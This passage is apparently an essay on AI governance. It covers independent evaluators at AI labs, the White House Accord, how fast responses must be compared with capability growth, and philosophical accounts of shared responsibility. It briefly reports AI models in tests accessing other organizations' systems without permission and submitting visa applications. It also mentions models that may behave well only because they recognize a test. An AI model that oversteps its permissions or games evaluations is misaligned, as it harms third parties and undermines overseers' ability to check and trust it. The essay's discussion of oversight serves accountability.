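This pressure may fall hardest on the most careful companies. A company that hires people because they worry about AI will employ more people who might protest, and one that calls itself responsible has more to lose from looking reckless. The staff letter fits this pattern. Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign it as OpenAI's, and xAI's were missing. If the careful companies slow down and the others don't, the developer least worried about AI will take the lead.

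Anthropic has made this argument itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes its statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but wouldn't start the wider discussion Anthropic thinks is missing. At least one rival wasn't waiting. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind said its latest Gemini model had improved because AI helped build it.

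Amodei replies that a careful company can lead others to be more careful. Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators the same day, which supports this argument, but letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Amodei admits that setting an example works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks being in the lead is not worth speeding up the field, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, and because a company can also set an example from second place.

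The objection is strongest against demands that a single careful company stop for a long time. It is weaker against a six-week delay, and weaker still against actions that can affect careless companies. California sued the company whose agents broke into Hugging Face, and the customers who deleted ChatGPT mostly helped a rival that had refused the Pentagon's terms. The staff letter avoided the problem by asking for tools to pace the whole industry. Employees who want to protect a careful company's position can press it to support a law that would also bind its competitors. They should also read the bill it sends to Congress, since a company can praise regulation in an essay and ask for something weaker in private.

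## Checking that promises are kept, and soon enough

An employee can compare what her company does with what it tells the public. Nearly everyone else has to take the company's word or rely on someone who has checked. Suppose the councillor's permit limits the data center to 40 megawatts, but only the company reads the meter. The limit makes no difference if the company never needs more than 40, and if it needs 50 next summer, it can exceed the limit without the council finding out. The limit affects what the company does only if the utility sends the council the readings and the council can act on them.

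Laws have the same weakness. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, but a company can easily leave out one that no outsider noticed. Several companies have disclosed incidents without being legally required to. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models accessed other organizations' systems without permission during tests, and similar disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that a State Department spokesman described another incident, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. The White House's AI task force then told companies to report such behavior, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The companies deserve credit for these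 disclosures, but outsiders can't tell how many incidents they missed or kept quiet.

### Three ways of letting outsiders in

On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR the employee-like access that Amodei promised in September. Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Outside testers usually see a model only shortly before its release. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can also observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff.

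OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It went further in mid-November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI.

The White House Accord covers more companies in less detail. President Trump signed it on 29 September with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the results.

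| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays? | METR's donors, though Anthropic provides equipment and access | METR takes no fee; OpenAI has offered other testers payment | Presumably each company |
| What can the company hold back? | Narrow categories of sensitive findings | Confidential information; it can also request a delay | Perhaps the whole report, which goes to a board committee |
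| Who sets the standard? | Anthropic defines the danger levels, METR chooses its methods | OpenAI defines the danger levels and agrees the scope with each assessor | Each company |
| What follows from a bad report? | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | The board committee should make sure managers fix the problem |

None of these checkers can stop a release, but Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), and publicity has some effect. In May, METR (2026) published a critical review of part of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise it. METR published its original and updated reviews together so readers could see what had changed.

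The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed to some. Stan lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can keep its promise to hire one by signing a contract.

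It can also sign that contract with almost anyone. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what counts as independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could help design a company's safety controls and then approve them. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, but she is right that these rules are missing. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

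### Whether a rival would believe the evaluators

Landemore and Tang doubt that a company's rivals would trust evaluators who work on that company's terms. Such distrust can change what a rival should do. In the earlier stag hunt example, a developer should pace only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it starts out 60% sure, and an evaluator then reports that the rival is pacing. If the evaluator would report this 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the developer should become 82% sure, and pace. But if the developer suspects that the evaluator is friendly to the rival and would report this 80% of the time when it is false, it should become only 63% sure, and race.

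In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties that close would have to turn down the audit.

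There are some good replies. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives the details). It has criticized Anthropic in public. It also works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has some reason to expect METR to treat the other the same way. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners have powers that METR lacks, and a bank can't make them leave, but METR publishes its findings, while they keep most of theirs confidential.

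These replies are reasonable for two companies in San Francisco, but they would be unlikely to persuade Beijing. METR has tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, because anyone can download them, but such tests don't show what a developer is training now. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles in 1987, each sent its own inspectors to the other's bases. A serious agreement between Washington and Beijing would probably need similar inspections, either by each other or by a body that both had helped set up.

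The best evidence that it matters who hires the checker comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The factories had to hire their own environmental auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories and tried a different system at some of them (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so they can't say how much the payment alone mattered.

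Anthropic seems to agree with the principle. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Claude, so it would lose business if its report scared them away.

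### What people can check without technical training

People need no expertise to notice a conflict of interest or a missing document that was promised. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Musk's xAI published a draft that month and promised a revised version within three months. In May 2025, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, noticed that xAI had missed the deadline, and reporters covered it. xAI published its framework in August.

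Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report on it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google had called the first version experimental, so the two sides could disagree about whether it had been released. The councillor can avoid that argument by defining the important words in her permit.

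A retired teacher could do the same for the accord. On 1 January she can check whether each of the six companies has named an auditor, and whether that auditor sells the company anything else. In February she can look for the minimum standards and ask whether the board committee met. If a company has published nothing, she can write to it, to a reporter and to her representative in Congress. She can also save copies of the promises, because companies sometimes rewrite them.

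An outsider can't check whether an auditor's tests were hard enough, or whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. She also can't compare a public report with evidence she isn't allowed to see. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. Outsiders could not have learned this from the public version, however carefully they read it.

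Even so, an evaluator can tell readers how much a redaction matters. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. In November, by contrast, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of research, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but the public had to trust METR's judgment rather than check its argument.

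### What journalists and whistleblowers add

Journalists and whistleblowers can reveal problems that evaluators never agreed to look for. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Former employees gave her documents, and OpenAI dropped the terms within about a week. An audit of OpenAI's models would probably have missed this, even though the terms discouraged the people most likely to know about problems with those models from speaking up.

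Journalists have no right to inspect a company's files, and a source may have a grudge or know only part of the story. A document is more convincing than an anonymous complaint, but the person who hands it over takes more risk.

Under California's frontier AI law, a company can't punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a company punishes an employee anyway, the employee can sue and recover legal fees.

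But the law covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It doesn't protect a recruiter who overhears something alarming, a contractor, or anyone who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, are broader. They also protect contractors, as well as people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

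Anthropic's employees gained another protection when the company's shares began trading in November. A 2002 federal law bars public companies from punishing workers who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic misled investors about a safety problem, a recruiter who reported it to a federal agency could be protected. Employees of OpenAI, which hasn't sold shares to the public, generally can't rely on that law.

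No law can guarantee that a whistleblower will find another job in a field where a few companies do most of the hiring. Voters could still ask for California's whistleblower protection to cover everyone who works for a developer, since a catastrophe is just as serious whoever notices it.

### How far AI moves during a delay

A check is useful only if a response can follow in time. Suppose a measure of AI's abilities doubles every *d* months, and a response needs *T* months to take effect. In that time, the measure grows by a factor of 2 to the power *T*/*d*. If *d* is 4, the measure doubles six times, to 64 times its starting value, before a law that needs 24 months takes effect. If people have agreed on a response in advance and can carry it out in three months, the measure grows only to about 1.7 times its starting value.

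METR measures the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In 2025, METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 4.3 months. The table applies both rates to some of the responses described earlier.

| Response | Months taken | Growth in task length at 7 months per doubling | At 4.3 months per doubling |
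|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger agreed in advance | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Taiwan's law on scam advertisements | 4 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| The EU's ban on nudification apps | 11 | 3 times | 6 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 9 times | 35 times |

At the faster rate, task length would grow by a factor of 48 in the 24 months it takes to pass a law. Halving the doubling time, *d*, squares that factor. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025. If task length doubled every 2.15 months, it would grow by a factor of about 2,300 before the 24-month law arrived, and by 2.6 before the three-month response. The 2,300 isn't a literal prediction, since it assumes that the same rate continues for two years, but the gap between a slow response and a fast one widens as AI speeds up.

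Task length doesn't measure harm. METR's tests mostly involve software tasks with a clear right answer, and a model that can do a twelve-hour task isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that can do a six-hour task. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what it can access and how well people defend themselves. Grok users, for example, made fake nude pictures without needing the model to do long tasks. Harm could also jump while task length grows steadily, because a single doubling might be enough for a model to break into a hospital's network after narrowly failing before. The factors in the table therefore show how outdated a legislator's assumptions may be, but can't be used to predict how many people will get hurt.

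### Agreeing on the response in advance

Much of the delay in passing a law comes from arguing over it, and people can do that before the law is needed. They would have to agree on what to measure, what level is too high, who decides whether a model has reached it, and what happens if it has. For example, a law could require a company to hold back any model that can break into a well-defended network unaided, until an independent evaluator confirms that the model's safeguards work. Engineers would have to design the test, but non-experts could help choose the level, because it depends on how much risk people will accept.

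Stock exchanges already have safeguards that take effect automatically. When the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. That happened four times in March 2020.

AI companies have written similar rules for themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a danger level defined in its safety policy. But a company can cancel its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back models if it couldn't guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, arguing that it wouldn't help for one company to stop while its rivals continued. The promise would have been harder to drop if it had been written into law or a contract with an outside party.

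The main objection to such rules is that people write them when they know least, and may then be stuck with their mistakes. China's stock exchanges introduced their own automatic halts in January 2016, at falls of 5% and 7%. Traders rushed to sell before trading stopped, which drove prices down faster. The exchanges closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators suspended the rule. An AI rule could fail similarly. If legislators in 2025 had tied a halt to FrontierMath's Tier 4, the halt would have taken effect when models solved the problems, whether or not those models had become more dangerous. A company could also train a model to score just below the limit.

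Chinese regulators undid their mistake within a week because they had the authority to suspend the rule. Collingridge favored decisions that can be reversed in this way. Legislators can limit the damage from a badly chosen trigger by making its first effect temporary, such as a 60-day delay and an outside review, and by requiring a new vote on the trigger levels every year. They also need to ensure that a company can't get a level raised just by complaining that it is about to reach it. A mistaken 60-day delay could still do harm if the model would have saved lives, so the strictest triggers make most sense for irreversible harms.

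The councillor can write a small version into her permit. If the utility's readings stay above 40 megawatts for a month, the company can't add servers until the council votes on a new limit. The clause expires after five years unless the council renews it.

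## Who is responsible for AI's direction, and how much

Suppose a manager at a town's data center ignores the limit on its power use. The center draws 50 megawatts one hot evening, and a nursing home loses power. Residents will want to know who is to blame, and they will want someone to prevent the next failure. The manager deserves the blame, but if he has since retired, he can't do the prevention. That job may fall to people who did nothing wrong, such as a councillor who took office last month. She has a forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to help bring about a good outcome.

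Arguments about AI often mix responsibility for causing a harm with responsibility for fixing it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Morgan, 2023) starts from the phrase "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and points out that people can disagree about who the actor is, in what sense the actor is responsible, and for which aspect of the event. Someone who says that AI companies are responsible for job losses may mean that the companies caused the losses, that they should pay for retraining, or both.

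### The usual conditions for blame

Blame normally requires that a person contributed to a harm, knew or should have known of the danger, and had enough control to act differently. In a hypothetical case, a company cuts short the safety tests on a new model and releases it. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network, and patients die.

| | Contributed? | Knew, or should have known? | Could have acted differently? |
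|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's director | Yes, she approved the release | Yes, she knew the tests were incomplete | Yes, by waiting |
| A legislator who voted against requiring such tests | Indirectly, if the bill would otherwise have passed | Partly, if experts had warned her | Yes, but she had only one vote |
| A subscriber who pays $20 a month | Barely | Only that AI carries some risks | Yes, but cancelling would have changed almost nothing |
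| Someone who never uses AI | Hardly, except perhaps through a pension fund | Only that AI carries some risks | She could have voted or complained |

Even if a rival would have released a similar model within weeks, that is a poor excuse for harm the director helped cause. In an example from *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013), Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house. The fires join and destroy it. The law holds both women liable, although either fire alone would have burned the house down. Barry and Ferracioli allow that there may be narrow exceptions when someone does harm to prevent a greater harm. A careful company that stays in the AI race to keep a careless one from winning is in effect claiming such an exception, so it should be able to show that its presence makes the race safer.

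Ignorance is a better excuse in AI than in most industries, because even specialists keep being surprised. But people still have some duty to find out. Clothing companies used to say that they couldn't know what went on in their subcontractors' factories, and campaigners answered that they should build systems to monitor the factories. Barry and Macdonald's *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* compares this to the legal principle of due diligence. By that standard, a director who cuts tests short can't excuse herself by saying she didn't know what they would have found.

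The subscriber's $240 a year is about six billionths of a company's $40 billion annual revenue, and it would be absurd to blame her for the deaths. Forward-looking responsibility depends much more than blame does on what people can do next. The legislator can introduce a better bill even if nobody blames her for the last one, and the person who never uses AI has as many votes as the subscriber.

### The problem of many hands

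Several people besides the director played a part. An engineer built the model, a tester noticed a gap and mentioned it once, a manager moved the deadline, and someone at the hospital put off a security update. Each can truthfully say that others contributed too and could have prevented the deaths. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials influence a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

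Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and whether she acted knowingly and freely, then examine her excuses one by one. Thompson thought two common responses, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organization as a whole, distort responsibility. Putting all the blame on the director excuses the manager who hid the tester's warning, while blaming the whole company makes the tester who spoke up as guilty as the manager who ignored her.

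That often leaves several people responsible for different things. The manager may be responsible for the deadline, and the hospital's employee for the missing update. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases.

Sometimes investigators can't trace the cause. If any of three companies' models could have written the criminals' code, the hospital may never learn which one did. Barry and Macdonald discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Gunther Teubner to divide the cost among the members of a network in proportion to their share of the network. A company with 40% of the market would then pay $40 million of a $100 million loss. Victims would get their money, but a careful company with many customers would pay for the failings of a careless one with few. Legislators could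 reduce that unfairness by letting a company pay less if its records show that its model wasn't involved.

### Young's social connection model

Some bad outcomes have no culprit, or more than one. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), by the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, describes one kind, which she called structural injustice. It arises when many people pursue their own ends, mostly within accepted rules, and together leave large groups at risk of domination or deprivation while others benefit. Her example is sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who cheats his workers deserves blame, but he may be close to bankruptcy and under pressure from exporters, who are under pressure from famous brands, whose customers want cheap shirts.

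Under Young's social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. Nobody has to prove which shirt led to which injury. People can meet this responsibility only by acting together, because one shopper who stops buying shirts won't change a factory. Young also wanted people to question conditions that everyone treats as normal, such as a fashion industry that gives more attention to advertising than to its workers.

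AI fits this description in some respects. Investors, engineers, cloud customers and chatbot users all keep the industry growing, and few of them intend to put anyone out of work or endanger anyone. But Young's model applies only if the outcome is unjust. An accelerationist who thinks that AI's benefits will far outweigh its harms could accept her whole theory and conclude that everyone should help remove obstacles to AI development.

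People can share a responsibility unequally. Young's *Responsibility for Justice* gives four grounds for asking more of some people than of others. They are power over the process, privilege (how much someone gains from the process and how easily they could change their habits), interest in changing the process, and collective ability (how readily someone can act with others). The ratings below are rough.

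| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory director | Very high | Very high | Mixed, since she shares the danger but profits from speed | High, with staff and other companies |
| Legislator | High | Usually low | Depends on her voters | High, through her party and committees |
| Paying user | Low | Some | Some | Low alone, higher in a large organization |
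| Someone who never uses AI | Low | Low | High if AI threatens her job | Depends on whether she has a union or local group |

The director should clearly do the most, and her financial interest in speed doesn't excuse her. The translator in the last row, who refuses to use AI, is a harder case. The translator may have more reason than anyone to want a change, and Young thought that victims share the responsibility for bringing one about. Garment workers, for example, know their factories best and have the most to gain. Young qualified this harsh-sounding view by adding that workers who can't organize safely need others to support them and put pressure on their employers.

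Young doesn't assign weights to her grounds, so two reasonable people could use them and disagree about how much responsibility the subscriber has. Marin, a political scientist, doubts that privilege and unequal influence are the right grounds. She thinks the responsibility comes from people's positions in the structure, because those positions give them the power to change it. Nurses' position, for example, gives them leverage over hospital software.

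### Whether shared responsibility lets the powerful off

If everyone is responsible for AI, a chief executive can say that society as a whole should decide and then carry on as before. The political theorist Maeve McKeown thinks Young paid too little attention to power. In *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, McKeown argues that powerful people and organizations have more "elbow room" than others because they have more resources. She calls structural injustice pure when nobody intends it and everyone is so constrained that they can hardly avoid taking part. She thinks many of Young's cases aren't pure. Homelessness, for example, is avoidable because people can foresee it and governments could prevent it, even if landlords don't intend it. It would be deliberate if powerful people kept the unjust conditions in place for their own gain.

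The race argument amounts to a claim that AI is a pure case. This is more plausible for competition between the United States and China than for competition between companies that answer to one government. Companies also have some freedom to act, judging by Anthropic's six-week delay. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies McKeown's categories to the narrower subject of the tests companies use to compare their models. It classes the injustices there as avoidable, which implies that the powerful have a moral responsibility to correct them.

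Barry and Ferracioli worry about what happens when people ignore a forward-looking responsibility. If Young's model considers only what people can do from now on, it never counts their past failures against them. Suppose a company spends 2027 making its models more capable and hires nobody to make them safe. In 2028 it could say that it lacks the staff for safety work, and that its more careful rivals should do the work because they are better able to. This would be unfair to the rivals, and it would give every company a reason to put off safety work.

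Young's position is partly defensible, because she never wanted to abolish blame. She wrote that convicting the thugs who beat factory workers doesn't absolve the brands, and she held that people with more power have more responsibility and that anyone can be criticized for doing too little. Her main worry was that blame works badly in practice, because executives who feel accused become indignant and look for someone else to accuse. She also thought governments and international bodies are most likely to act when citizens insist. Telling citizens that AI is solely the companies' problem would relieve the companies of that pressure.

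Barry and Ferracioli reply that once Young holds people to account for failing to act, her view comes close to the ordinary model of blame that she criticized. That seems a minor drawback. Barry and Macdonald also doubt that blaming the powerful makes everyone else complacent. When campaigners blamed Nike for sweatshops, many shoppers felt more involved because they were wearing the shoes. People might react similarly when a company is blamed for a chatbot they use every day. The public can share a duty to press for safer AI and still blame the companies that could have helped but refused.

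### Whether one person makes a difference

Many people accept all this and still do nothing because they think their actions won't matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In a version of one of his examples, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. One switch adds so little current that the victim can't feel it, but a thousand switches cause agony. Each person can say their own switch made no difference. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if nobody would notice its effect alone.

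He also warned against dividing the result by the number of people involved. Suppose four people can save 25 lives, but a fifth joins them instead of saving someone else, who then dies. She should have saved that person, because the four didn't need her. Dividing the total would credit her with five lives and make joining seem like the right choice. Similarly, the hundred-thousandth signature on a petition may do less good than the first letter to a utility commissioner.

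In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that an individual act usually matters, at least on average. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most customers have no effect on the order, but one in 25 triggers it. A customer who can't tell whether she is that one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, or one chicken on average. More generally, if *n* acts together do harm *B* and a smaller amount of good *g*, each act has an expected value of (*g* − *B*)/*n*, which is negative.

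The same reasoning applies to an AI company that orders more chips for every 10,000 new subscribers. Each subscriber has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an order for enough chips to serve 10,000 people. Critics point out that businesses keep spare stock and capacity, so a single purchase may be much less likely to trigger an order than this reasoning assumes. That objection is fairly strong for chatbots, because AI companies plan their data centers years ahead and would hardly notice one cancellation.

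The torture machine is a harder case for Kagan because no single switch seems to trigger anything. He argued that at least one switch must make a difference to how the victim feels, because otherwise a thousand switches together couldn't. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that this doesn't follow if pain has no sharp boundaries, just as adding grains of sand eventually makes a heap even though no single grain does. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms*, a 2013 blog post, defends Kagan by arguing that either many of the acts each do a little harm or a few do a lot.

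Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* argues instead that a person can play a real part in a result that doesn't depend on that person alone, and that this part isn't superfluous as long as the result is still uncertain. This describes much political action better than Kagan's butcher example does. There is probably no exact number of letters that changes a governor's mind, but each letter can help until she has decided. An election does have an exact threshold, so it is a good test of Kagan's method.

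### What one vote is worth

Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and a win for the better side would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. That win is worth $30 billion in total, so a vote for the better side has an expected value of $3,000. The voter's own share is a thousandth of a cent, and the rest goes to other people. On this calculation, a selfish person has no reason to vote, but someone who cares about the rest of the country has quite a good one.

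The $3,000 value holds only if she knows which side is better. If she picks the better side only 55% of the time, she does good in 55 cases out of 100 and equal harm in the other 45. That leaves a net benefit in 10 cases out of 100, so the value falls to a tenth, or $300.

Her chance of deciding the election depends heavily on where she lives. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimated the chance at about 1 in 10 million in the states where a vote mattered most in 2008, such as New Mexico and Virginia, but 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. At the average odds, the $300 falls to $50.

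In an election without an electoral college, the size of the electorate has surprisingly little effect on how much a vote is worth. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who shows that unless the result is a foregone conclusion, a voter's chance of deciding it can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. A bigger electorate makes a decisive vote less likely, but more people then share the benefit. In a town with 10,000 residents and 4,000 voters, if the better side winning a council election were worth $100 to each resident, a vote by someone who knew which side was better would be worth roughly $250 to the town as a whole.

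The $100 is the least certain number. For AI policy alone it might be nearly zero, because the winner may not keep her promises, or the president may veto her bill. But it could also be much larger. If electing the better side would reduce everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000, and a life is worth $10 million, the benefit would be $1,000 a person. However, the more someone's estimate depends on a danger that experts dispute, the less sure she should be that she knows which side reduces it.

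The 55% accuracy figure matters most for the duty to be informed. A voter who is right half the time adds nothing on average, and one who is right 45% of the time does $300 of expected harm at the original odds. Brennan's objection to uninformed voting is strongest for voters who are wrong more often than right, though few of them know that they are. Raising accuracy from 55% to 60% would double the value of a vote, from $300 to $600. If that took ten hours of reading, each hour would be worth $30 to the country, but only $5 at the average American odds.

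A voter has some duty to be informed about AI, but probably not to spend her weekends reading about it, especially since reading can make her more confident without making her more accurate. People with more influence have a far greater duty. A legislator who may cast the deciding vote on a $30 billion bill should study it until he understands it.

### How much anyone can demand

On a strict utilitarian view, everyone must relieve suffering wherever it occurs until doing more would hurt them too. Young rejected this view as too demanding, but recognized that her own model could become so as well. Most people contribute to many structural injustices, and nobody can work on all of them. She leaves people some discretion over how much to do, although others may criticize them for doing too little.

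Barry and Macdonald usefully separate how binding a duty is from how much it requires. A duty can be hard to excuse and still take very little effort. A subscriber may have a firm duty not to spread a fake video of a candidate, which takes her no effort. The director's duty not to release a model she knows to be dangerous is just as firm, but fulfilling it could cost her company billions.

People can decline to help steer AI, especially if they contribute to other causes. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* argues that everyone has a responsibility to participate in global civil society, which includes campaigns and voluntary groups. That work doesn't have to involve AI. A nurse who spends her free time on malaria may do more good there than at a hearing on data centers, and it would be odd to call her irresponsible. A person who does nothing for anyone has a weaker case for declining,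 because she benefits from hearings her neighbors attend and laws they fought for. But people who decline to help are still responsible for their own decisions about AI. A director who approves a dangerous AI release can't excuse it by saying she chose to spend her energy on malaria.

People with little time or power have less responsibility for AI's direction. Barry and Ferracioli suggest excusing those who have no influence over a process, can't find out how to improve it, or could act only with great personal sacrifice. A cleaner with two jobs might be excused for the last reason. A council that holds its hearings at two in the afternoon should reschedule them before criticizing her for not attending.

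People outside the countries that build frontier AI have a stronger claim. A farmer in Malawi can't vote for Congress, regulate OpenAI or strike at an American hospital, but a catastrophe would affect him just as much. Some philosophers hold that justice binds only people who live under the same government, and that we owe others only basic humanitarian concern. Young thought justice depends on social connections, which cross borders. AI companies sell to people around the world and create some risk even for those who never buy anything.

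The voting example counted only benefits to Americans, so it left out the farmer. If the better side would also make eight billion people elsewhere $10 better off, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election would be worth another $8,000 on average, which is more than its total value to Americans. For anyone who counts foreigners even partly, voters in the countries that build AI have a greater responsibility than the original figure suggests. They owe people in other countries at least some protection and a chance to be heard.

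Being heard may not be enough. The political theorist Owen describes a dilemma in Young's work. A structural injustice can be fixed fairly only if the people who suffer from it have the power over decisions that the injustice denies them. If Americans design a safety regime for Malawi without asking anyone there, they may prevent a disaster and still treat Malawians as people who don't get a say. A seat on a global citizens' assembly would be a start, but the farmer would still depend on governments he can't vote out.

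## Dividing the work between the public, experts, companies and governments

The farmer in Malawi, the laboratory director and the nurse may all share some responsibility for AI, but they can't all do the same job. Somebody has to notice that a model has become dangerous, and somebody else may have to stop the company that built it. Young's four grounds help us judge how much effort to expect from each person, but they don't settle who should do what.

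### Three rules for assigning a task

It makes sense to give a task to whoever knows most about it, has the power to carry it out and has the least to gain from doing it badly. Sometimes one person meets all three conditions. A night nurse, for example, knows how often a hospital's software raises false alarms, can report it and gains nothing by exaggerating.

With frontier AI, usually no single party meets all the conditions. A company knows its model best and is the only one that can retrain it, but it may lose money if it finds a serious fault. A legislator wouldn't lose that money but can't see the test results. It is then safer to split the task and have someone with different interests check whoever leads.

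Giving a task to the people who know most about it can go wrong, as it did in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft because they understand the designs. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about software that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing's engineers were probably still the right people to run most of the tests, but the agency also needed enough staff of its own who understood the software.

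A check does little good if the checker sees only what the company shows it. Suppose a company overlooks or hides one dangerous fault in five, and a checker that runs its own tests also misses one in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one fault in 25 will get past both. But if the checker only reads the company's summary, it will miss every fault the summary leaves out, so at least one in five will get through.

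No government has tried these rules as a set, and nobody has shown that they lead to better decisions about AI. The rules are generalizations from cases such as the factory auditors in Gujarat, who became more honest when the factories stopped choosing and paying them, and the residents of Cambridge, who judged a risk after scientists on both sides had explained it. Another weakness is that somebody has to decide who has the least conflict of interest, and that person may have a conflict too.

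### Who leads, who checks and who can object

The table applies the rules to seven tasks in governing a frontier model. For each task, whoever leads has to do the work, whoever checks it can demand the information needed to find mistakes, and whoever can object has a right to an answer.

| Task | Public | Independent experts | Companies | Legislatures and regulators | Courts and press | International bodies |
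|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a change | Can object | Check | Lead | Check | Check | – |
| Explaining it | Can object | Lead | Can object | Check | Check | – |
| Setting acceptable risk | Lead | Check | Can object | Check | Can object | Can object |
| Deciding | Can object | Can object | Can object | Lead | Check | Check |
| Enforcing | Can object | Check | Can object | Lead | Check | Check |
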